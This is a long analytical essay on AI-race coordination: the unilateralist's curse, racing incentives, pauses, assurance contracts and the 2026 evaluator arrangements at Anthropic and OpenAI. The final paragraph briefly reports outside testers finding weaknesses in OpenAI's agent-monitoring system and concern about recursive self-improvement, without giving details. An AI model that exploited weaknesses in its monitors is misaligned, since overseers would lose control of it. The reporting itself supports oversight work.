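In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, but the damage required only one person who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that can arise even when everyone in a group wants what is best for all.

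Suppose each member can carry out some plan alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the plan is in fact harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one member overrates it, whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse. If each of N members makes the mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

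1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten members who each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 40%. Darley and Latané used the same formula to calculate the chance that at least one listener would help the seizure victim, where a high probability was desirable. The table compares the unilateralist's curse with the volunteer's dilemma with c/b = 0.2.

| Players | Volunteer's dilemma: nobody does the useful act | Curse: somebody does the harmful act |
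|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 23% |
| 10 | 17% | 40% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 99.4% |

In theory, larger groups do worse in both the volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse. Experiments contradict that prediction for the volunteer's dilemma, but the curse requires only that players make independent mistakes, not that they follow an equilibrium strategy.

How often a member errs depends on how harmful the plan is. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that each member's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the plan's true value is −1, a single person would go ahead 16% of the time, a group of four about 50% of the time and a group of ten 82% of the time.

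One remedy is for each member to demand stronger evidence. If good and bad plans are equally common and most are worth little either way, each member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the plan's value at more than 1. The chance that somebody carries out the harmful plan then falls from 50% to 9%. If a plan is worth +1, the group would still carry it out 94% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues leave private losses and gains out of their model, but adding them shows how the curse relates to free-riding. A member that loses 1 by acting, and weighs this loss as heavily as the benefit to the group, will act only if its estimate is above 1. In a group of four, this higher threshold exactly offsets the curse. If the member gains 1 by acting, it will act whenever its estimate is above −1, and the chance that somebody carries out the harmful plan rises to 94%. Releasing a model usually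 earns money and delaying one usually costs money, so developers are likely to release too often and delay too rarely.

The curse also favours release over restraint because a developer can release a model without its rivals' agreement, but cannot stop frontier development if they continue. If a pause works only when everyone joins, the same formula gives the chance that at least one developer blocks it. When each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful pause to be harmful, the pause fails about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

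"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" for groups whose members can each act alone but disagree about whether acting would help. Under this principle, each member should become less willing to act alone. Members could pool their evidence, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic in the group, or defer to a vote. If ten members each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that a majority vote would be wrong is about three in a million. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at the Asilomar Conference in February 1975.

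A vote among AI developers would be less reliable than that figure suggests. Developers read the same research and face the same commercial pressures, so they could all make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought doing so was a bad idea. For example, a researcher who refuses to build advanced AI would have no say in a vote among companies that build it.

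Conformity can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has usually benefited society. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may look that way, but suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been too deferential, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The objection is weaker for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

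### Racing as a service

A developer can regard racing itself as the sacrifice. In Tan's main model, where both players' systems are equally likely to be safe, the cost of a catastrophe cancels out. Tan then considers a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Let p_self be the chance it gives of a safe outcome if it deploys first, and p_rival the chance if its rival does. V, I and D are again the value of a safe system, the cost of deploying it and the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the follower gets no share of V, the developer compares these payoffs:

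Deploying first: p_self × V − (1 − p_self)D − I

Letting the rival go first: −(1 − p_rival)D

Deploying first is better by:

p_self × V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the expected damage that the developer thinks it would prevent by deploying first. The next table shows how valuable the system must be before the developer deploys it, if deployment costs 10 and the developer puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 80%.

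| Chance it gives the rival of a safe outcome | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 | Threshold if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 79% | 11.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 6.25 | Below 0 |
| 70% | 0 | Below 0 |

If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, a developer that thinks it is just one percentage point less likely than its rival to cause one would deploy a system even if the system earned it nothing. It would give up 10 to reduce its own expected loss by 10 and its rival's by the same amount, so it would see itself as the volunteer and its rival as the free-rider. A larger catastrophe also makes such a developer race harder, so the people who most fear AI may have the strongest reason to build it.

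Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of three developers. Amodei has argued that being at the frontier gives Anthropic leverage over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk has presented his company xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman has described US-led AI as the only protection against authoritarian alternatives.

Developers who reason this way believe that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will lead. They also think that safety researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how those models fail, and that governments are more likely to listen to a company that makes them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described similar thinking there. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish, reports him as saying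 that Anthropic understands the risks well but believes nobody else will act responsibly, so it must reach powerful AI first.

The argument is sound if the developer is safer than its rivals and they will continue regardless. But two rivals cannot both be the safer one. If both have a 75% chance of a safe outcome, but each thinks its own chance is 80% and its rival's is 70%, both will race to prevent a danger that neither can reduce by winning. The developer most confident in its own safety is also the most likely to have overestimated it. Suppose five developers each have a true chance of 75% and misjudge it by a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the most confident developer will put its own chance at 81%.

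Tan describes the saviour premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse. The comparison is inexact, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, whereas a would-be saviour thinks it matters a lot who deploys first. But in both cases, the most optimistic player decides for everyone.

A developer that hurries to deploy before a less safe rival can also lose its safety advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If 24 months of research would give a developer an 80% chance, 18 months would give it only 70%. The developer would then be no safer than a rival whose own chance was 70% if it deployed six months early to beat that rival.

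Like the main model, this formula assumes that the rival will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back, and that both players would get nothing if they both did. If the system is worth 30, a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000, and the developer gives itself an 80% chance of a safe outcome and its rival 70%, then the developer should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that its rival would too. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Such fears would lower the developer's estimates of both p_rival and the chance that its rival would hold back.

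A company that enters the AI race to make it safer also adds a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started xAI. In Gan's model, extra competitors speed up the race, so a new company reduces the overall risk only if it is enough safer than its rivals to outweigh the added speed.

Some of Anthropic's own staff are unsure how safe its work will prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He thought the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade was above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This suggests that p_self may be low, which would make the chance that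 everyone might stop worth more, though it does not show that Anthropic's rivals are equally safe.

### The case against slowing down

Some people deny that slowing AI would help anyone. In the two-developer game, their view means that h, the value each developer gets from a single delay, is less than zero. They have no reason to want a volunteer, so better ways of sharing the burden of a delay would not change their minds.

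One objection to a pause is that it would delay economic growth. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5% and calls it "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). If a pause put off that faster growth by a year, output in every later year would be about 0.5% lower. For someone who cared only about output, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered by more than half a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that ended all production.

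The loss from a pause is much larger for anyone who expects more growth from AI. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 12%, a one-year pause would reduce later output by about 9%, so it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about nine percentage points to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out people who might die waiting for a cure that AI would have found sooner, and everything besides output that a catastrophe would destroy.

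*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares stopping AI to "shutting off the source of nearly all growth". A reader replied that growth would still rise above 5% a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because people would go on adapting existing systems to uses such as robotics. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Yglesias (2026) adds that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used for something else. Both arguments suggest that a pause in developing new models would do less economic damage than a ban on AI, but they do not show that the damage would be small.

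Critics also dispute the danger. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias answers that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Someone can consistently expect AI companies to prosper for years and still fear an eventual catastrophe.

Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* also presents the claim that a pause would be dangerous, because people learn to defend against misuse through hands-on experience. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause, so the claim is convincing only if the most important flaws appear in models that nobody has built yet.

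The second objection is that a rival would press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to Cowen, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued that slowing AI down or nationalising it would make the United States lose its technological race. On this view, staying ahead protects the whole country, and a developer that pauses is shirking its share of the work.

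People who fear China's progress often worry that its AI will work and give China power over them, rather than that it will cause an accident. Suppose a player would lose H if its rival gained that power. Letting the rival go first then carries an extra expected loss of p_rival × H, where p_rival is the chance that the rival's system works. This term can be added to Tan's formula. With H at 100 and p_rival at 70%, the extra loss is 70. The saviour premium is only 10 if the loss from a catastrophe is also 100 and the player rates its own chance of success at 80%.

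If the rival becomes more careful, an accident becomes less likely but the rival's victory becomes more likely. When D and H are equal, these two effects cancel exactly, and news that the rival has improved its safety work does not make the player less willing to race. A promise by China to develop AI more carefully would therefore not reassure an American official who feared a Chinese success as much as a Chinese accident.

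Even people who share these fears can disagree about what to do. In a discussion among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, one objected that China would catch up in chips and computing during a long pause. Another replied that because China is still behind, it has more reason to agree to a pause now than it will have in two years.

A third group suspects the motives of those who call for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in technology companies, including AI start-ups, while Doctorow has long criticized big technology companies. On the podcast *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, by Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), Doctorow argued that the investment bubble and the new working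 arrangements built on AI matter more than what the technology can do. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of his book, praises his work but challenges his cynicism about the AI safety movement.

The timing of Anthropic's appeals has fed the suspicion. Fudan University (2026) notes that in June the company called on developers to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Observers linked its warnings to that valuation. But a company that profits from a warning may still be right about the danger, and companies do not usually attract investors by warning that their product might kill everyone.

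Whether restraint protects established companies also depends on the rule. As Sacks argued, the fixed costs of compliance burden small companies most. A limit on the largest training runs directly affects only companies that can afford them, though it may also stop a well-funded challenger from catching up. Someone could therefore support slowing frontier AI development but oppose a particular law because it protects established companies.

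### Investors, executives and staff

Most of the models treat a developer as one player with a single cost and a single benefit, but some people in the company lose more from a delay than others. Investors lose money if the delay lowers the value of their shares, though they lose less if they also own shares in rival developers, since some of the customers who leave one company go to another. Executives may lose their jobs if directors or shareholders think they have given away the company's lead. Most employees keep their salaries during a delay, so they may lose little, but one who resigns in protest can lose a great deal.

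If a delay would cost the shareholders 30 and reduce their expected loss from a catastrophe by 20, they would oppose it. But suppose several leading researchers would quit without the delay, and losing them would cost the company 15. The delay then has a net cost of 15, so the shareholders gain by accepting it. The danger and the market are the same in both cases, so a model with a single player would show the difference only as an unexplained fall in c.

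Senior staff may also want something different from what their company is doing. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no developer could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that, until developers shared safety standards, voluntary slowdowns would become common. At the time, OpenAI was about to sell its most capable model to date.

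Coxon went further and gave up his shares to do it. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested, so he could have kept his by waiting two more months. Other researchers had left Google over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

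The sacrifice made his warning more believable. He told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which addresses the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. He kept shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic suffered, but he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

Coxon could give the warning alone, but he could not bring about the slowdown he wanted. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called for more coordination and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His announcement drew more than 115 million views within two days, but Anthropic could replace him and continue training. He was therefore a volunteer in Diekmann's sense only for the warning, since a slowdown would have required action by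 many more employees or by the executives who direct them.

Hubinger replied by publicly agreeing that AI could kill everyone, and he stayed in his job. Staff at Anthropic may therefore have been able to speak out without giving up much, although Hubinger spoke second and was much more senior than Coxon. Coxon's resignation probably attracted more attention because he gave something up.

The case for staying is the saviour argument on a smaller scale. An employee who leaves may be replaced by someone who worries less about safety, but everyone in the company can tell themselves the same thing. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of accepting that the race would happen anyway. Employees can make speaking out less risky by doing it together. By September, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed the statement calling for tools to pace the frontier,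 according to Fudenberg and Koh's references, and no company could easily punish so many people. Researchers could also pledge to refuse work if enough others joined them.

The law protects some employees who report a danger but does little for those who resign over the general direction of the industry. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports inside the company.

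These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include a pretraining researcher like Coxon. They do not cover social media posts or replace shares that an employee gives up by resigning. Coxon also had no violation to report. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later.

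Extending protection to every employee and every kind of disclosure would bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each of a thousand employees had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding to publish something dangerous, such as the details of a security flaw, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Protecting only reports to officials reduces this danger because any employee can then raise the alarm without deciding what the public should see. But the officials then become players too, and a warning achieves nothing if they wait for someone else to act.

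## Conditional promises and enforcement

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead, and a researcher who resigns alone may give up a job without slowing anything down. Either could promise to act on the condition that enough others make the same promise. An agreement made of such promises is called an assurance contract. Crowdfunding websites use one when they collect the money pledged to a project only if the pledges reach a target.

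### Promises that wait for others

An assurance contract sets out what signatories must do, how many players have to sign, and by when. Each player then decides whether to sign, and those who sign must act only if enough players have signed by the deadline.

In the stag hunt between two developers, a developer that delayed its release alone lost 3 and protected nobody, so it had to be more than three-quarters sure that its rival would delay too. A contract that takes effect only if both sign removes that loss. Signing is worth 1 if the rival also signs and 0 if the rival refuses, while refusing is always worth 0, so a developer cannot lose by signing, however little it trusts its rival.

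The contract helps less when it needs fewer signatures than there are players. In the earlier threshold game, three of five developers had to share accident records before anyone could recognise a dangerous pattern. Recognising it added 10 to every developer's payoff, and sharing took 2 from the payoff of each developer that shared. Suppose a contract takes effect once three have signed, and only the signatories share.

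| Other developers that take part | Share without a contract | Sign the contract | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

A developer no longer loses 2 when too few others take part, so even a small chance that two others will sign makes signing worthwhile. But it still gains 2 by staying out when three others sign. In the equilibrium where all five choose at random, each signs 77% of the time and the contract takes effect 91% of the time, about the success rate in the better equilibrium without a contract.

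A contract that needs all five signatures removes this temptation, because a developer that stays out gets nothing. But any one developer can block it. If each has an independent 5% chance of refusing for some other reason, such as a hostile board, the contract fails 23% of the time. If it needed only three signatures, it would fail about 0.1% of the time.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed paying people who sign if the contract then fails. When every signature is needed, even a small payment makes signing the best choice whatever the others do. In theory, everyone therefore signs, and the backer who promised the payment never has to make it.

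### Cheating after signing

In the stag hunt, a developer that signed and then secretly released its model on schedule would get 0 instead of 1, so it has no reason to cheat and the contract needs no penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same developer would get 2 instead of 1, and the rival that kept its word would get −1. The contract protects a developer from a rival that openly refuses, but not from one that signs and cheats.

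A penalty can remove the temptation to cheat if the penalty times the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. Here the gain is 1, so if the signatories would catch only a quarter of cheats, the penalty has to be above 4. A contract to delay releases is much easier to enforce than a contract to slow training, because releases are public and training happens inside the company. Secrecy can also create the temptation to cheat, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

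### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed that a dangerous discovery at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and selling that model and similar ones, and withholds related research.
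3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out what went wrong and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
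|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought the mutual auditor best balanced what would be good for society with what developers might accept, though they wanted a legal requirement eventually.

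Under the scheme, a developer loses less by reporting a bad test result honestly, because its rivals pause too and it gives up revenue but no ground to them. Each developer also has a reason to help the others with safety, since a rival's failed test would stop everyone's work. But the lost revenue alone may tempt a developer to hide a bad result or train its models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett also warned that a front-runner might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, and that lagging developers might want one to catch up.

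Another weakness of contracts is that courts rarely force a company to do what it promised, and usually make it pay damages instead. A developer with a very profitable model might pay the penalty and carry on, so Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue. They also suggested that cloud computing companies could cut off customers that ignored a pause.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law aims to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less or innovate more slowly, and an agreement to pause might do both. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Alaga and Schuett noted that American courts might not accept public benefit as a defence. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that existing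 exemptions, including one for joint research, would only partly protect developers. It recommends involving the government and possibly passing a new exemption.

Alaga and Schuett's workarounds make the promises weaker. Developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it, but they would then lack the assurance of a joint contract. Alternatively, an auditor could tell the other developers about a failed test, so that competitors never talk to each other. This preserves more of the scheme because each developer would contract with the auditor, though Alaga and Schuett did not claim to have settled whether it is legal.

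Some critics want the law to stay as it is. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that an exemption would let "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing the frontier would protect Anthropic from newcomers. Limiting the exemption to pauses called for by an independent auditor would partly answer both objections, because the developers could not choose when to slow down.

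### A pledge for researchers

Employees could try to slow development themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, describes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading developer sign. It lists the developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out or come to work but do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

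A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish only the number of signatures at each developer, without naming the developers. A survey would first find out whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge and what values of N and K they would want.

Secrecy and the threshold protect a researcher from being the only one to speak out, but signatories who walk out could still lose their pay or their jobs. Researchers in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Employees in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

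The proposal also faces practical difficulties. The organisers must confirm that each signatory works where they claim to, without alerting the employer, and according to the proposal, every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner to obtain it. Signatories must also be able to withdraw, at least when they change jobs, but they could then drop out as the total neared the threshold.

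Requiring signatures from every developer makes the pledge a weakest-link good. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would do so is only 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese developers would raise that to 33%, but their researchers could continue working during the walkout. One reader estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need participants from xAI. The reader also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that a walkout would still slow progress but that the opportunity might be closing.

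### Who would punish a cheat?

Suppose five developers agree to pause and one secretly carries on. The other four would benefit if somebody exposed it or took it to court, but whoever did so would pay the lawyers and make an enemy. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) examines this difficulty. Punishing people who do not contribute is itself a contribution to the group, so members may leave that to others as well.

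When one punisher is enough, the four honest developers are in a volunteer's dilemma. If stopping the cheat is worth 10 to each of them and a developer loses 2 by punishing, the mixed equilibrium leaves a 12% chance that nobody acts. If a punisher loses 6, the chance is 51%. If, in this second case, there is also only an even chance that anyone notices the cheating, the cheat escapes about three-quarters of the time, and the penalty must be about four times the cheat's gain to deter cheating.

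The benefit of punishing a violation also depends on whether it deters later ones, since punishment cannot undo the violation itself. If the cheat is about to win the race, each of the other developers may lose more by punishing it than they gain, in which case none of them will volunteer. Any developer can punish a cheat by resuming the race, but that brings back the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

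Heckathorn also described "hypocritical cooperation", in which a member presses others to contribute without contributing itself. This can help the group, because encouraging or punishing others may be easier than doing the work. An example would be a developer that lobbies for a limit on the pace of AI development while it keeps racing. If the limit passed and covered everyone, the developer's earlier racing would matter less.

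Developers could avoid relying on a volunteer to punish violations by arranging the punishment in advance. Each could leave a deposit with an auditor when it signed the contract and lose the money if the auditor found a violation. All of them would pay their share of the auditor's costs at the same time, and the contract would not take effect until they had. The remaining risk is that the auditor might avoid finding violations in order to keep its clients.

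### Models of commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of punishing unsafe teams in an AI race. The first sanctions every team that skips precautions. The second lets teams choose whether to promise to be safe, and sanctions only those that break the promise. Teams copy each other, so the more successful strategies spread.

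Punishing every unsafe team can backfire. Suppose that teams without precautions develop AI 1.5 times as fast but have a 20% chance of losing everything. Two unsafe teams in a race can then expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as two safe teams, so a rule that slowed them down would leave them worse off. Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones whenever the risk is below a third. Sanctions are useful when the risk is in the range described earlier, from 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues found that voluntary promises backed by sanctions led to the better outcome in every short race they considered, whether the other teams or an institution imposed the sanctions.

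A simplified version of the race shows how often the sanction has to work. Let the prize be worth 1 and the risk be 50%. Two safe teams each expect 0.5. A team that promises to be safe and then cheats will win if it isn't caught. It also gets the prize sooner, so it expects 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If a sanction would slow the team enough to lose the race, cheating is worse than staying safe once the chance of being caught is above a third.

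These results may not carry over to a shared catastrophe. In this kind of model, each team bears the risk of its own failure, so an unsafe team outside the agreement does not harm the signatories. If its failure would harm everyone, its freedom to stay out is the main weakness of a voluntary scheme. The results also depend on there being many teams that learn by imitation, while the frontier has only a few developers.

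LaCroix and Mohseni (2022) used a different evolutionary model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* to study why developers might ignore ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. Following the guidelines requires some sacrifice, and everyone may suffer a loss if too few developers do so. LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation is more likely when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice and people think the risk of failure is high.

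A one-off threshold game illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose 60% of a group must comply to avoid the danger, and each member gives up a tenth as much by complying as it would lose if the danger occurred. In a group of five, one member's choice determines whether the group reaches the threshold at most 37.5% of the time, so complying can be worthwhile only if the member thinks that missing the threshold would bring at least a 27% chance of the loss. This minimum rises to 38% in a group of ten and 55% in a group of twenty. An agreement among the leading developers would therefore be easier to sustain than one covering the whole industry, but only if those developers took the danger seriously.

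### The promises of September 2026

Developers' earlier promises had a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments that the first of them had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measured what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they said, particularly on security. But a promise that outsiders cannot check gives rivals little assurance, even if the company keeps it.

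Other promises were too vague to score. Many developers had said what they would do if their models became dangerous. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described these commitments as often "relatively vague" and explicitly preliminary, and defended this approach as a quick way to learn what works. But a company can also revise a preliminary promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic, for example, pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped the pledge in February 2026. If the pledge had been part of a contract with other developers, Anthropic would have needed their consent to change it.

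On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading developer would first give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not anyone else followed. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment, and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

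Anthropic's promise was unconditional, so it was not an assurance contract. Anthropic could go first because letting evaluators in takes staff time and risks leaks but does not require slower development. It also raises few antitrust questions, since no one agrees to produce less. The second step would require slower development and raise antitrust questions. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He expected embedded evaluators to make later agreements easier to verify.

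On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls on its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
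- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and that Trump called it "morally binding". Gan expects it to do little to slow the race because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

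The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories say they are committed to the checks whether or not the law requires the checks. No company's duties depend on what the others do, so the accord doesn't protect a cautious developer against a careless one. This lack of protection matters little for checks that mostly benefit the company itself, such as stopping its models from breaking into other companies' systems.

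### What Anthropic and OpenAI carried out

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI announced its own pilot with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

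| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Each group sees the models, data and records that its assessment needs |
| Publication | METR needs no prior approval, but Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence |

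The Anthropic column comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. For OpenAI, the details come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from Apollo's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the newsletter writer thezvi.)

OpenAI's pilot is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally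 confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The access is also temporary. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

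OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It presented the pilot as supporting its commitments under the accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets that commitment but not Altman's stronger one, and he worries that the company is retreating to the weaker promise. He still welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to let these groups in.

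Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to the original promise, though Mowshowitz doubts that any developer has given evaluators the full access of an employee. Even developers with nothing else to hide have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, and that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The payment would be a small part of Accenture's revenue, but it still gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

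Outside reviews have already produced uncomfortable findings. In a review METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. In November METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research, and NPR reports that the result increased concern about how close developers were to recursive self-improvement. Both reviews used kinds of access that are narrower than embedding and that developers had granted before, so they show that outsiders can find problems but not yet what embedding them adds.

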